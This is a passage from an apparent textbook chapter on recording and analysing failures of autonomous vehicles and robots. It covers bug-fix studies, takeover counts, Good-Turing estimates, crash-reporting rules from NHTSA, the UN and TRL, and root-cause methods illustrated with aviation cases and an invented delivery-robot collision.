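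Both classifications are still in use. In *A Comprehensive Study of Bug-Fix Patterns in Autonomous Driving Systems*, Chen, Huai and colleagues (2025) started from Garcia's categories and studied Apollo and Autoware again, with a larger sample. They searched 15,099 merged pull requests (proposed code changes that the project accepted) for words such as "fix", "bug" and "incorrect", and kept those that repaired a bug by changing a single file. This left 1,331 fixes, 338 from Apollo and 993 from Autoware. Two researchers labelled each fix independently, then resolved any disagreements. Repairs to path planning, data flow and configuration were among the most common.

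The fixes make up 18 percent of Autoware's pull requests and 3 percent of Apollo's. The projects may differ in how they describe and divide up their changes, and both affect the filter's results, so the gap does not necessarily mean that Autoware has more bugs.

Chen and colleagues also suggest judging severity by symptom, and treat a program crash as clearly worse than a display error. This works for most software but is less reliable for a car. If the perception program crashes and the car detects the failure, it can pull over. A perception program that keeps running but places a pedestrian two metres from her actual position may be far more dangerous, yet Chen and colleagues would put this defect in a milder-sounding category, incorrect behaviour that does not end the program. A defect record should rate severity by what the defect could have caused on the road.

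Other projects have a different mix of defects. Tang and colleagues studied 235 bugs in openpilot, open-source software that steers and brakes many ordinary car models under a driver's supervision. The neural network had its own class of bugs, but the survey reports that the largest class, at 31 percent, concerned the interface with particular car models, followed by planning and control at 26 percent. For drones, Wang and colleagues (2021) examined 569 bugs in PX4 and ArduPilot, the two main open-source autopilots, and identified eight types peculiar to drones, including wrong limits, parameters and initial values. Operators can adjust hundreds of parameters on these autopilots, so a drone's defect record also needs a copy of the settings it was flying with.

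Public trackers are bound to under-represent defects in data and training, so these findings don't show that most defects in autonomous systems are in ordinary code. A repository often contains the finished network but not the images or training runs that produced it, so outsiders can see that the network performs badly but can't find the mislabelled images responsible. A search for "fix" or "bug" will also miss the repair, because developers typically submit it as a large new file with a note such as "update model". If they changed a configuration file at the same time, the single-file rule would exclude the repair too.

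The categories add to the problem. The list of root causes that Chen and colleagues inherited includes "data", but the term refers to incorrect data structures and misused pointers (references to locations in memory). A set of training images with no wheelchair users has no obvious place in the list. As the earlier wheelchair example showed, nobody may have recognised the gap as a defect.

Collections of deep-learning faults have the opposite weakness, because they cover training but rarely include systems similar to a car. *An Empirical Study of the Realism of Mutants in Deep Learning* (2025) uses several such collections and sorts their faults by Humbatova's taxonomy. Typical faults include a wrong loss function (the measure of error that training is meant to reduce) and a poorly chosen learning rate. One of the faulty networks has four layers and was trained on 13 examples. Another has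 four separate faults, which is a good reason to let a defect record list more than one cause.

SCSC expects that, if incorrect outputs count as failures, even the best learned component will have an error density orders of magnitude higher than that of traditional safety-critical software. Companies' internal records ought to contain many such errors that are missing from the public trackers, but the companies rarely publish them.

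### Why takeover counts mislead

For years, the most widely quoted public figures on driverless cars in development were counts of takeovers, which California calls disengagements. The state's Department of Motor Vehicles required companies with test permits to report them every year. A disengagement meant switching out of autonomous mode because the technology had failed or because the test driver had to take control immediately for safety. Newspapers and companies divided distance by takeovers and ranked the results.

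The second half of that definition depends on a driver's judgement about what would have happened without the takeover. In the trolley example, the safety driver braked 20 metres from the man at 38 km/h. With the half-second delay and dry-road braking assumed earlier, the car could have stopped in about 15 metres, so it still had roughly half a second in which to react, and it might have done so. One company might report the takeover as necessary, and another might call it a precaution and leave it out. Engineers can simulate what the car would have done next, but they have to guess how the man would have responded.

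Hawkins and colleagues warn that people who monitor an autonomous system, such as safety drivers, are likely to miss many occasions when they should intervene, because monitoring is dull and humans are bad at it. A low number of interventions may therefore mean a good car or an inattentive driver. Safety drivers may also override a system that was behaving safely, and make things worse. Even when they are right to take over, they don't regain full control at once. In one experiment that Hawkins and colleagues cite, drivers needed about 35 seconds to stabilise the steering.

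The choice of roads can affect the number of takeovers more than the software does. Suppose a car needs one takeover per 10,000 km on motorways and one per 500 km in cities. A company that does 90 percent of its testing on motorways will record 29 takeovers in 100,000 km. If it does 90 percent in cities, it will record 181 with the same car. Publishing the count tempts companies to choose easy roads, which makes testing less useful, or to tell safety drivers to wait a little longer before they intervene, which makes it more dangerous.

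In April 2025 the department proposed replacing the disengagement report with reports of more specific events, including system failures that affect driving, hard braking and vehicles that become immobilised. These are better suited to comparison, since sensors can measure hard braking without anyone having to judge what would otherwise have happened. They can still miss defects, because a car that fails to notice a pedestrian doesn't brake hard, and if the pedestrian jumps clear there may be nothing to report.

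Inside a company, takeovers are still among the most valuable events to record, because each one shows where an attentive person found the scene worrying. The record should include who or what ended autonomous mode, the driver's own explanation, and what the planner was going to do over the next few seconds. The company should not use the record to score the driver or the project, because people will then write it with the score in mind.

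### The chance that the next failure is new

Before deployment, a team can also use well-kept records to estimate roughly how much of what can go wrong it has already seen. The method is called the Good-Turing estimate. Alan Turing devised it during wartime codebreaking, and his colleague I. J. Good published it in 1953. Biologists use it to estimate how likely the next animal they catch is to belong to a species they haven't recorded.

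Suppose a team has sorted 200 failures into types, and 30 of the types contain only one failure each. If *N* is the number of failures and *n*₁ the number of types seen exactly once, then:

P(next failure is of a new type) ≈ *n*₁/*N* = 30/200 = 15%

To see why, suppose the 200 failures arrived in random order. The last one would have been of a new type only if no other failure shared its type. That is true of 30 of the 200, so the last failure had a 15 percent chance of being new. The next failure should have about the same chance.

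The estimate's standard error is approximately √(*n*₁ + 2*n*₂)/*N*, where *n*₂ is the number of types seen exactly twice. If *n*₂ is 12, the standard error is about 3.7 percentage points, and the 95 percent range is about 8 to 22 percent.

The calculation assumes that the failures are independent and that the next one will come from the same source as the others. Two hundred failures from one wet afternoon at one junction don't meet these assumptions, and neither do failures from repeated runs of one simulated scene. A tool like DriveFuzz deliberately searches for scenes that cause failures, so it finds a different mix of failures from those on the road. Moving to another city also changes the source, so the old estimate may be far too low.

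The estimate also depends heavily on how the team sorts failures into types. If the only types are perception, prediction, planning and control, each will probably contain many failures, and the estimate will be zero. If the team treats every failure as unique, the estimate will be 100 percent. A sensible rule is to put two failures in the same type if one correction would probably remove both. The team needs to settle on its rule before calculating the estimate, because otherwise a manager who wants a lower figure can get one by merging types.

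Repairs can raise the estimated chance that a failure is of a new type, even though the car has improved. Suppose the team completely fixes a few types that accounted for half of all failures. The car now fails half as often, but the chance that a given failure is new doubles from 15 to 30 percent, because unseen types are as frequent as before and known ones are rarer. The number of new types per kilometre is therefore a better measure to track. With one failure every 1,000 km and a 15 percent chance that it is new, a new type should appear about every 6,700 km. A fleet that drives 50,000 km a day would encounter seven or eight new types daily.

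Such a fleet would be hard to call ready. SACE requires developers to demonstrate that their list of hazardous scenarios is complete and correct, and a team that keeps finding new types of dangerous failure at that rate can't credibly do so. A low estimate proves much less, because a car with no unseen types of failure might still run red lights every week due to a known defect that nobody has fixed.

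The estimate also treats all failures alike, so stopping awkwardly outside a supermarket counts as much as failing to detect a child. The team could restrict it to severe failures, but there will probably be too few for a precise estimate. For example, if the team has recorded eight severe failures, in which three types appear once and one appears twice, the estimate is 38 percent, with a margin of more than 50 percentage points either way.

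## Recording failures in service

When a safety driver brakes for a pedestrian, the developer also learns that something went wrong. Once the car carries passengers without a safety driver, the operator has to learn of failures in other ways. Some of the most dangerous failures are those the car's software did not detect, and these tend to be the most poorly recorded.

### How an operator learns of a failure

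The car itself is the richest source of data on failures in service. Onboard software detects triggers, which are measurable signs of possible trouble, and saves the data around each one. *Automated Vehicle Safety Assurance* (Perren, Reed and colleagues, 2022), a proposal that the British transport research company TRL wrote for the UK government, lists many signs that a car could monitor, including hard acceleration or braking, loss of grip, and a short time to collision. Time to collision is the distance to another road user divided by the closing speed. For example, a car doing 38 km/h is 1.1 seconds from hitting a pedestrian 12 metres ahead.

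The software can calculate time to collision only for road users on its object list. In the earlier example of the man with the shopping trolley, suppose the car had no safety driver and the list showed a stationary object at the kerb but no pedestrian. The software couldn't calculate a time to collision for him, and the car wouldn't brake hard. After he jumped back, the car's log would look like that of any other trip.

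A few triggers could still catch this. Perren and colleagues suggest monitoring changes in how the software classifies an object, and unusual acceleration by surrounding vehicles, whose drivers may be swerving to avoid the car. A developer could also flag any "stationary" object that suddenly moves, as the man did. Perren and colleagues also suggest a monitoring system separate from the driving software. This would help less if both systems had learned from the same images, because both might then miss people with trolleys.

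Triggers also produce false alarms. A proximity trigger can't distinguish a car that hit a pedestrian from one that passed close to her, so someone has to check the recording before counting the event.

Other failures reach the operator through people, each of whom is in a position to notice only some of them:

| Source | Likely to report | Likely to miss |
|---|---|---|
| Remote-assistance staff, who advise cars that get stuck | Cars that stop and ask for help | Confident mistakes, because the car never asks |
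| Passengers | Frightening or uncomfortable driving | Events out of their view, and everything that happens while the car is empty |
| Police and fire crews | Blocked roads, ignored hand signals | Near misses with no officer present |
| City staff | Repeated trouble at one junction | Isolated events |
| Press and social media | Striking events in busy places | Dull failures, quiet streets |

Remote-assistance staff can also cause failures, for example by telling a car that a closed lane is open. ISO 21448 covers remote assistance when it can lead to a hazard, so an operator should record what the staff member saw and told the car, as well as what the car did.

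Emergency services report failures that on-board triggers are particularly bad at finding. A car that stops in front of a fire engine may log a low speed, no contact and plenty of space on every side. The harm is the delay, which appears only in the fire service's records. In July 2026 the head of NHTSA said that companies must quickly address a "clear pattern" of interference with emergency vehicles, according to Claims Journal's *Companies Must Address Self-Driving Car Interference With Emergency Vehicles, NHTSA Says* (2026). Law360's *NHTSA Says AVs Must Stop Interfering With First Responders* reports that the transport department said a vehicle that cannot deal safely with first responders is a danger to the public.

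The man with the trolley is the least able to report anything, because he may not know which company runs the car and has no app for making a complaint.

An operator can estimate how many failures it has missed by comparing two sources of failure reports. Ecologists use this method, called capture–recapture, to count fish. Suppose that in one month the on-board triggers detect 60 failures to yield and people report 20. If 12 failures appear in both sets, the triggers caught 60 percent of the failures that people reported. If they also caught 60 percent of all failures, the total is 60/0.6 = 100, of which the operator knows of 68 and has missed about 32.

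This estimate assumes that a failure found by one source is no more likely than any other to be found by the second. In practice, both sources will pick up the dramatic events, which makes the overlap too large and the estimate too low. The method also can't count failures that neither source could detect, such as an unregistered near miss that the pedestrian never reports. The estimate of 32 is therefore closer to a minimum than to a best guess.

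### What recorders keep and what they lose

Cameras and lidar produce too much data for a car to keep all of it. A common solution is to hold recent data in a buffer and save it permanently only when a trigger fires. If no trigger fired and a passenger complains the next morning, the car may have overwritten the recording. Operators can reduce this loss by keeping a compact log of every trip, with the object list and the planned path but not the images.

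Most new cars, driverless or not, also have an event data recorder, usually in the unit that controls the airbags. The long-standing US specification has it keep five seconds of speed, braking and similar data from before a crash, and in December 2024 NHTSA adopted a rule extending this to 20 seconds. The recorder suits crashes between vehicles. Its standard trigger is a change in the car's speed of at least 8 km/h within 150 milliseconds, and hitting a person changes a car's speed very little. If a car weighing 1,800 kg and travelling at 50 km/h hits a man weighing 75 kg, and the two then move together, conservation of momentum gives a change of

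50 × 75/(1,800 + 75) = 2 km/h

The recorder may therefore save nothing. Even when it saves data, the speed and braking records show that the car failed to slow but not why, because the recorder stores no images or object lists.

A data storage system for automated driving is meant instead to establish whether the human or the software was driving. *UN Regulation No 157* (2021) governs systems that keep a car in its lane for long periods without commands from the driver. Cars approved under it must log the time of events such as the system switching on or off, asking the driver to take over, or starting an emergency manoeuvre. A taxi with no driver doesn't need a log to establish who was driving. The new UN rules for driverless vehicles also require a storage system, which Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA adopts draft global regulation on automated driving systems* describes as recording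 safety-relevant performance data. How useful those recordings are to an investigator will depend on whether they include what the software detected and what it planned to do.

In 2017, Alan Winfield and Marina Jirotka proposed an "ethical black box" that would continuously record a robot's sensor inputs, internal state and decisions, so that investigators could find out why it acted as it did. The proposal fits a robot that chooses between explicit options, since the box can store the options and the choice. A single network that turns images into motor commands may have no intermediate decision to store, but engineers could still rerun it on the recorded inputs.

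Recorders on large ships store much more data than those in cars. A modern voyage data recorder holds at least 48 hours of data in protected capsules, one of which floats free if the ship sinks, and 30 days in another unit. The data include radar images and conversations on the bridge, which often reveal what the crew believed was happening. On a crewless ship, software logs would have to replace these conversations.

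Severe crashes can destroy evidence on any vehicle. Perren and colleagues warn that damage to the recorder or to the sensors that trigger it may skew the data towards milder events. Sending a summary to a server within seconds helps if the car has a signal.

### The US crash-reporting order

In the United States, the main reporting duty comes from NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025), in effect from 16 June 2025 until April 2028. It covers automated driving systems, which do all the driving in at least some conditions, and "Level 2" assistance, which steers and controls speed while a human supervises. Only companies that NHTSA has named must report, and only crashes in which the system was on at some point between 30 seconds before the crash and the end of it.

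| What happened | Automated driving system | Level 2 assistance |
|---|---|---|
| Someone dies or goes to hospital for treatment, an airbag deploys, or a vehicle hits a pedestrian, cyclist or other vulnerable road user | Five days | Five days |
| A vehicle needs towing | Five days | No report |
| Damage probably exceeds $1,000 | 15th of the next month | No report |
| Less damage, but the automated vehicle hit something or was the only vehicle involved | 15th of the next month | No report |
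| Less damage, and another vehicle hit the automated one | No report | No report |
| A near miss, or a blocked fire engine | No report | No report |

The deadlines run from when the company has notice of the crash. NHTSA defines notice broadly enough to include a newspaper article, a customer's complaint or a lawsuit, even if the company has not verified the facts. The five days are calendar days, with no extension for weekends. A company that later learns something materially new about a crash subject to the five-day deadline, such as a more severe injury, must update the report by the 15th of the following month.

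The definition of a crash is also broad. It includes a collision between other road users if an automated vehicle's braking or steering contributed, or allegedly contributed, to it. For example, a car that brakes for a plastic bag and causes two vans behind it to collide counts as involved, even if neither van hits it. But if a van gently bumps the car and the damage is below $1,000, the company doesn't have to report it. A car that brakes for no good reason could be bumped dozens of times before a collision is serious enough to be reported to NHTSA.

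NHTSA's *Agency Information Collection Activities* (May 2026) explains that the agency chose the damage rules to filter out cases in which another vehicle hits a stationary automated one. The agency accepts that automated technology can contribute to a crash even when the car is stationary, but expects minor bumps to be less informative than other crashes. It also refused to require reports of near misses because of the extra work for companies. After reading 14 comments, it left the order unchanged, and it plans to make it a permanent regulation.

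A report must include the vehicle's identification number, whether the automation was on, how the company learned of the crash, the worst injury alleged, the damage, what the vehicle was doing before the crash, whether airbags deployed, what data exist, and a narrative. It must also state whether the vehicle was within its operational design domain. A company that files a late, incomplete or untruthful report can be fined up to $27,874 per violation per day, up to a maximum of about $139 million for a related series of violations. Companies don't always report everything. In 2023, Cruise's first reports of a crash left out that its car had dragged a pedestrian.

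NHTSA can investigate failures that the order doesn't cover, including the blocked fire engines, using complaints, press reports and its power to demand information. Manufacturers must also notify it of any safety-related defect they find, whether or not there has been a crash. NHTSA proposed AV STEP, a voluntary programme on safety and transparency, but has since withdrawn the proposal, according to Crowell & Moring's *NHTSA proposes updates to federal brake standards for autonomous vehicles* (2026).

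In the US, the pilot in charge of a small drone has a comparable duty to report, within ten days, any accident that seriously injures someone, knocks anyone unconscious, or does more than $500 of damage to property other than the drone. The pilot does not have to report a drone that loses track of its position and drifts low over a crowd without touching anyone, which is the same gap as in the rules for cars. A pilot who supervises several automated drones at once may not notice such an event.

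### What the US reports can and cannot show

NHTSA publishes the crash reports every month on its page *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting*. Outsiders often use the reports to rank companies, but the page gives several reasons why a simple ranking will mislead.

Crashes are under-reported because a company can report only those it knows about, and many cars with Level 2 assistance send the manufacturer little or no data. Suppose two manufacturers each have 1,000 reportable crashes. If one learns of 95 percent of them through its data connection and the other learns of 20 percent through customers, they will report 950 and 200. The manufacturer with better crash data will then appear almost five times as dangerous. The order also doesn't require a company to look for details missing from its first report, so an injury listed as unknown can remain listed that way.

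The order doesn't require companies to report mileage either. NHTSA expects to receive reports of about 5,425 crashes a year involving automated driving systems and 3,704 involving Level 2 assistance. These totals don't show which is safer, because millions of cars have Level 2 assistance, far fewer can drive themselves, and the reporting thresholds differ. NHTSA defends the order by saying it was designed to give early warning of defects and never meant for "apples-to-apples" comparisons. That defence is reasonable for a single bad crash, which deserves attention whatever the mileage, but less convincing for a pattern of crashes. Twenty similar crashes could mean a new defect or just a fleet that has doubled in size. NHTSA can ask for mileage once it opens an investigation, but having it earlier might help the agency decide whether to open one.

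Companies may ask NHTSA to keep three fields confidential: the version of the automation, whether the vehicle was within its operational design domain, and all or part of the narrative. These are probably the most useful fields for an outsider trying to trace a defect. Without the version, outsiders can't tell whether crashes began after a software update. NHTSA also removes the day of the month and the last six characters of the vehicle's identification number to protect privacy. It tracks recalls, including Waymo's, in a separate system, which makes it hard to match corrections to crashes.

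Duplicates are easier to handle. A first report, an update and a second company's account of the same crash make three rows in the file. NHTSA assigns a shared identifier to reports of the same incident, but the identifier may be wrong or missing if a company enters the vehicle's number incorrectly. Anyone counting crashes should keep only the latest version of each report, then check by hand for reports that share a city, month and description.

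Researchers can calculate crash rates from the reports when a company publishes its mileage. Kusano and colleagues at Waymo did this in a 2025 study of 56.7 million miles that the company's cars had driven without anyone at the wheel through January of that year. They took Waymo's crashes from the reports to NHTSA and its mileage from the company's website, then compared the rates of 11 types of crash with those of human drivers in the same places and on similar roads. At junctions, Waymo's cars were in 96 percent fewer injury crashes with other vehicles than the human benchmark, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 87 to 99 percent.

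A difference that large is hard to explain by faults in the data. The authors work for the company, but it must report crashes and faces penalties for leaving them out, which makes the crash counts more credible than voluntary ones would be. The mileage has no equivalent check. The study also leaves out failures that don't involve a crash, so the same fleet could have an excellent injury record and still obstruct ambulances.

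### The UN regulation and ISO 21448

The UN's rules for driverless vehicles will require reports from manufacturers in many other countries, but as of December 2026 they are not in force. The United Nations (2026) notified governments of the draft, numbered Regulation 185, on 30 July, after the vote in June. It becomes binding at the end of January 2027 unless more than a fifth of the countries in the underlying agreement object within six months of the notification. Countries can also opt out individually. The regulation covers cars, buses, lorries and some light vehicles, according to GlobalAutoRegs (2026), a service that tracks vehicle rules.

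The regulation will require manufacturers to monitor their vehicles in service and report "critical" and "significant" occurrences. Japan's representative explained at a March meeting of the UN forum, summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026), that the rules rely more on safety management, the safety case and in-service reporting than on strict pass-or-fail tests. If a manufacturer's monitoring misses failures, the authority that approved the vehicle has few other ways to find out that the safety case was wrong.

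The usefulness of the reporting duty will depend on its definitions. GlobalAutoRegs describes draft guidance that contains reporting templates and thresholds but creates no new obligations. The forum had the guidance on its agenda for November 2026. In April 2026, Connected Automated Driving's *After-deployment continuous assessment of Automated Driving Systems* described in-use safety assessment, a supporting practice, as conceptual and not yet operational.

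The United States belongs to a different UN agreement, which has a companion regulation with similar content. NHTSA's *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026) explains that each country in that agreement is expected to start its own process for adopting the rules, but may reject them if it gives its reasons. American companies therefore have no reporting duty under the companion regulation unless the US government adopts one.

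ISO 21448, the standard on hazards that arise when nothing has malfunctioned, also covers this subject. In 2022 ISO added clause 13, which has no equivalent in the 2019 predecessor, to address what happens after the manufacturer activates a function for customers. The clause covers topics for observation and a process for evaluating and resolving issues. In the trolley example, the manufacturer would first need a way to notice that the car fails to yield to people pushing large objects. It would then have to judge whether the risk was still acceptable and, if not, change the system or restrict where it operates. ISO gives field monitoring of incidents as an example of an operation-phase activity, and an incident need not be a crash. A company that follows the clause closely will therefore record many events that the US order leaves out.

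### TRL's proposal for Britain

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 lets the government require safety information from companies, makes it a crime to withhold or falsify some of it, and obliges ministers to monitor how automated vehicles perform. The Act leaves the details to later regulations, and in 2025 the government said it aimed to have the full scheme in place in the second half of 2027. TRL's proposal predates the Act and has no legal force, but it describes in unusual detail how such monitoring could work.

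Perren and colleagues begin by showing that counting deaths is too slow a way to establish that automated vehicles are as safe as existing traffic. Urban roads in Great Britain had 4.84 deaths per billion vehicle miles in 2019. An automated fleet would have to drive about 612 million miles without a death to show with 95 percent confidence that its death rate is no higher. A hundred vehicles driving day and night at 20 mph would need almost 35 years, and developers would have replaced the software many times by then. Perren and colleagues would still count deaths, because they could reveal much sooner that a fleet is dangerous.

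They therefore want regulators to use leading indicators as well, such as near misses, traffic violations and departures from the operational design domain. These happen far more often than crashes, but, as Perren and colleagues acknowledge, nobody has yet established how well they predict crashes. Counts of hard braking, for instance, favour a car that fails to detect pedestrians, because it doesn't brake for them.

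The proposal divides the work as follows:

| Step | Who does it |
|---|---|
| 1. Collect events, with their context and the distance driven | The operator, with the manufacturer accountable |
| 2. Combine the data for the reporting period, separate them by conditions and calculate rates | The manufacturer |
| 3. Collect comparable data on human drivers | The regulator |
| 4. Set targets and thresholds | The regulator, with the approval authority accountable |
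| 5. Compare the fleet with human drivers and with its own past | The regulator |
| 6. Impose new requirements, change the vehicle's approval, and report to the public | The regulator, with the approval authority accountable |

In the second step, the manufacturer removes false alarms and divides the number of events by exposure, usually the distance driven. It does this separately for conditions that affect risk, such as the type of road. Here is an invented fleet that drives 100,000 miles in each of two quarters:

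| | First quarter | Second quarter |
|---|---|---|
| City centre | 30 near misses in 50,000 miles (6 per 10,000) | 14 in 20,000 miles (7 per 10,000) |
| Suburbs | 10 in 50,000 miles (2 per 10,000) | 20 in 80,000 miles (2.5 per 10,000) |
| Total | 40 in 100,000 miles (4 per 10,000) | 34 in 100,000 miles (3.4 per 10,000) |

The total rate fell by 15 percent even though the rate rose in both places, because the fleet moved most of its driving to the suburbs, where the rate is lower. A regulator who saw only the totals would wrongly conclude that the fleet had improved.

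Suppose the regulator has set a threshold of 6.5 near misses per 10,000 miles in city centres. The second-quarter rate exceeds it, so the regulator compares the result with the safety case that the manufacturer submitted for approval. If they don't agree, the regulator can require a correction, and the approval authority can change the terms on which the vehicle operates. Fourteen events is a very small number, so a sensible threshold would also allow for chance.

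Most of the data on human drivers needed for the third step don't exist. Police records cover crashes but not near misses, and some indicators, such as switching out of automated mode, have no equivalent for human drivers. Perren and colleagues suggest fitting cameras and sensors to ordinary cars, in a research study or in commercial fleets. Without this work, the regulator could compare a fleet only with its own past, which would favour a company that started badly because its early record would be easier to improve on.

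The manufacturer's role in the second step is a more awkward problem. The manufacturer would decide which events were false alarms and how to divide the driving into categories, and would only have to inform the regulator. It could hide the city-centre result by combining it with the result for the suburbs. The paper calls for guidance to make manufacturers present data consistently, but the regulator should also fix the categories in advance and check a sample of the rejected events.

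Under the American order, NHTSA publishes individual crashes by named companies, but without mileage. Under TRL's scheme, TRL would calculate rates properly, but it would show each manufacturer's comparison only to that manufacturer and publish figures only for the scheme as a whole. The published information from either would be of little help to someone choosing between two taxi services.

### Lawsuits, silence and protected reporting

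Companies have a reason to dislike all these duties, since a report to a regulator can become evidence in a lawsuit or a headline. An engineer who knows this may write less or avoid investigating a near miss at all. Consumer Reports' *CR Comments to NHTSA on Crash Reporting for Automated Driving Systems* argues that mandatory reporting remains essential to NHTSA's work. Reporting can be essential and still have this effect, because near misses are easier to hide than crashes. Hiding a serious crash is risky because it usually leaves police records and an injured person, whereas often nobody outside the company knows that a near miss happened.

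Aviation separates mandatory accident notification from confidential reporting. Operators must notify US investigators of an accident immediately. For lesser events, pilots, controllers, mechanics and cabin crew can send a confidential report to the Aviation Safety Reporting System, which NASA has run since 1976. NASA cannot punish anyone, because the aviation regulator is a different agency, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). NASA staff remove identifying details before they share a report. The FAA doesn't use these reports to bring cases, and it generally waives the penalty for an unintentional violation if the person reported it within ten days and has no recent violations. These protections don't cover accidents or crimes.

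The aviation example is therefore a good argument for adding a protected channel for near misses, but not for weakening the duty to report crashes, which aviation kept. NHTSA objected to near-miss reports because of the burden on companies, which a voluntary scheme would largely avoid. Voluntary reports can't provide reliable rates, though, because nobody knows what share of events people report.

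The scheme would need careful adaptation for driverless vehicles. A pilot who reports a mistake is protecting a licence, while a taxi company mostly fears damages and bad publicity. The closest equivalents to the pilot are individual employees, such as a remote assistant who sent a car the wrong way or an engineer who knows that a filter is discarding near misses with pedestrians. They would need protection from their employer as well as from the regulator. The protection should cover the report but leave the vehicle's original data available to courts. Otherwise, a company could keep damaging evidence from an injured person by reporting it.

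## What makes a cause a root cause

Investigators usually find many causes for a recorded failure. They then decide which to call root causes, since the organisation will try hardest to correct those. Two competent teams can investigate the same failure by different methods and recommend different corrections.

### The but-for test

By the simplest test of causation, A caused B if B would not have happened without A. Lawyers call this the but-for test. Suppose a delivery robot hits a parked car after its brakes fail. It would have stopped if the brakes had worked, so the brake failure was a cause.

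The but-for test gives the wrong answer when two defects are each sufficient to cause the crash. Suppose the brakes had failed and the software had also never commanded a stop. Fixing only the brakes would not have prevented the crash, because nothing would have applied them, and fixing only the software would not have prevented it either. Neither defect therefore counts as a cause under the test. The usual solution is to test each defect with the other one absent. If the software had been correct, working brakes would have prevented the crash, so the brake failure counts as a cause, and the same reasoning applies to the software. An investigator therefore shouldn't drop a defect from the list just because correcting it alone would have changed nothing.

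Redundant systems produce the opposite pattern, in which several faults each pass the test. Johnson and Holloway's *Questioning the Role of Requirements Engineering in the Causes of Safety-Critical Software Failures* describes an airliner engine that shut down in flight in 2002 because both channels of its electronic controller had failed. One channel had a memory error and the other probably had cracked solder joints. The engine would have kept running if either channel had worked, so both faults were causes.

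The test also counts far too many things as causes. The robot would not have hit the car if the owner had parked elsewhere, or if the customer had not ordered lunch, but neither fact helps anyone prevent the next crash.

The test requires a judgement about something that never happened, and that judgement can be poorly supported. Johnson and Holloway criticise claims that an accident would have been avoided if the developers had used some favoured technique. Showing that a technique can detect a type of fault is much easier than showing that it would have found the particular fault behind an accident. With a learned component, the test may give only a probability, because a better-trained network might have made the same mistake.

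### Direct, contributing and root causes

Many organisations sort causes by their role in the incident. The U.S. Department of Energy's *Causal Analysis* (2024), a guide for the department's laboratories and nuclear sites, defines a direct cause, which others call the proximate cause, as the immediate events or conditions that caused the incident. A contributing cause makes the incident more likely in combination with other causes but does not cause it alone. Root causes are the factors that, if corrected, would prevent the same or similar incidents from recurring. For less serious incidents, the department accepts a quicker search for an "apparent cause", the most probable cause that local managers have the power to fix.

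The but-for test concerns one past incident, whereas calling something a root cause under this definition is a prediction about future ones. *Alternative Causal Analysis Techniques*, a chapter from a handbook on incident investigation, similarly distinguishes causal factors, which characterise an individual incident, from root causes, which threaten future safety. The prediction depends on what counts as a similar incident. A stronger cable will do if the company only wants to avoid another snapped brake cable, but the robot needs a second brake if the company wants to avoid any loss of braking.

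Leveson (2011), in *Engineering a Safer World*, considers these labels arbitrary and describes cases in which they did harm. In 1994 an Airbus A300 flown by China Airlines crashed at Nagoya, Japan, killing 264 people. Earlier incidents had led to a modification of the flight-control computers. But investigators had not labelled the computer problem a cause of those incidents, and the service bulletin only recommended the modification. The airline decided the modification wasn't urgent and put it off until the computers next needed repair.

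### The stopping problem

An investigator can always trace a chain of causes further back. Suppose a robot's brake cable snapped because it was worn. Nobody noticed the wear because mechanics inspected the robots only twice a year. Inspections were that rare because the company had cut its maintenance budget, and it had cut the budget because its investors wanted a profit. The investigator has to stop somewhere, but the chain itself doesn't show where the right place is.

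Leveson lists several reasons why investigators stop looking for causes where they do. They may reach a familiar kind of event, a departure from a standard, or the first cause they think somebody can correct. The evidence may run out. They often stop at a human action because it is hard to trace causes "through" a person, and sometimes they stop because the next cause would embarrass the organisation. Of these reasons, only the possibility of correction has much to do with preventing another accident.

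The DC-10 airliner shows how an accident can recur when the search for its cause stops at the wrong point. In June 1972 a cargo door opened in flight over Windsor, Ontario. Part of the cabin floor collapsed, damaging the control cables that ran through it, but the pilot managed to land. The manufacturer, McDonnell Douglas, attributed the incident to the baggage handler who had closed the door, and looked for a way to stop handlers from forcing it. Yet the door could look properly closed from outside when it wasn't, and the cockpit warning could fail. Accident investigators and engineers at a subcontractor had recommended design changes. In March 1974 the same sequence of events destroyed a full DC-10 near Paris, killing 346 people. The regulator did not order modifications that removed the hazard until after that crash.

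Investigators who agree on the events may still disagree about why they happened. In 1995 an American Airlines jet crashed near Cali in Colombia after a pilot, intending to select a radio beacon called Rozo, typed "R" into the navigation computer. That selected a different beacon, and the aircraft turned towards mountains. Leveson gives seven explanations for the wrong entry, including a hurried pilot, a missed cross-check, a chart that labelled the beacon "R" when the computer required "ROZO", poor training and the lack of an international standard for navigation databases. All seven are plausible, and each suggests a different correction.

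### A delivery robot hits a cyclist

The effect of the investigator's method is easiest to see when the facts stay the same. Here is an invented collision in which a delivery robot drives across a cycle path and into a cyclist, who breaks her wrist. The investigators establish that:

- The collision happened at 16:30 in November, at dusk.
- The robot's camera network did not detect the cyclist. Its training images included very few cyclists at dusk.
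- The radar did detect her, but the software discarded the detection because the camera had not confirmed it. Engineers had added this filter in July, after robots kept stopping for metal bins.
- In October the operations manager had extended the service from 16:00 to 20:00. Nobody reviewed the safety of the change, because the company's review procedure covered only software.
- A remote supervisor was watching video from twelve robots. The cyclist was visible for two seconds.
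- In the previous fortnight, two people had complained about near misses with cyclists at dusk. Customer service apologised to them and told nobody else.

### Five whys

The simplest method is to ask "why?" about five times and correct the last answer. It comes from Toyota, where the production engineer Taiichi Ohno considered it the basis of the company's scientific approach. An investigator might reason as follows:

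1. Why did the robot hit the cyclist? It didn't stop for her.
2. Why didn't it stop? The camera network missed her.
3. Why did the network miss her? It had learned from very few images of cyclists at dusk.
4. Why were there so few? The team recorded images only during service hours, which then ended at 16:00.
5. Why did the team do that? The data plan did not require images from any other time of day.

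The corrective action is to change the data plan, record cyclists at dusk and retrain the network.

But another good answer to the second question is that the software discarded the radar detection. It did so because engineers had added a filter to reduce unnecessary stops, which were delaying deliveries. The delays mattered to them because the company judged their team mainly on delivery times. An investigator who followed this chain would change the team's targets and might never look at the training data.

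Card (2016), in *The problem with ‘5 whys’*, shows the same thing for a hospital patient who received someone else's medicine. One chain ends at the poor design of a printer for patients' wristbands, another at a belief that equipment outside direct clinical use isn't critical to safety, and a third at a culture of "just get the job done". Card's full diagram has more than 75 causes and contributing factors, so a single chain identifies less than 3 percent of the places where the hospital could act. Card concludes that investigators should abandon the 5 whys. The U.S. Department of Energy considers the method useful for finding apparent causes but doesn't prefer it for determining root causes.

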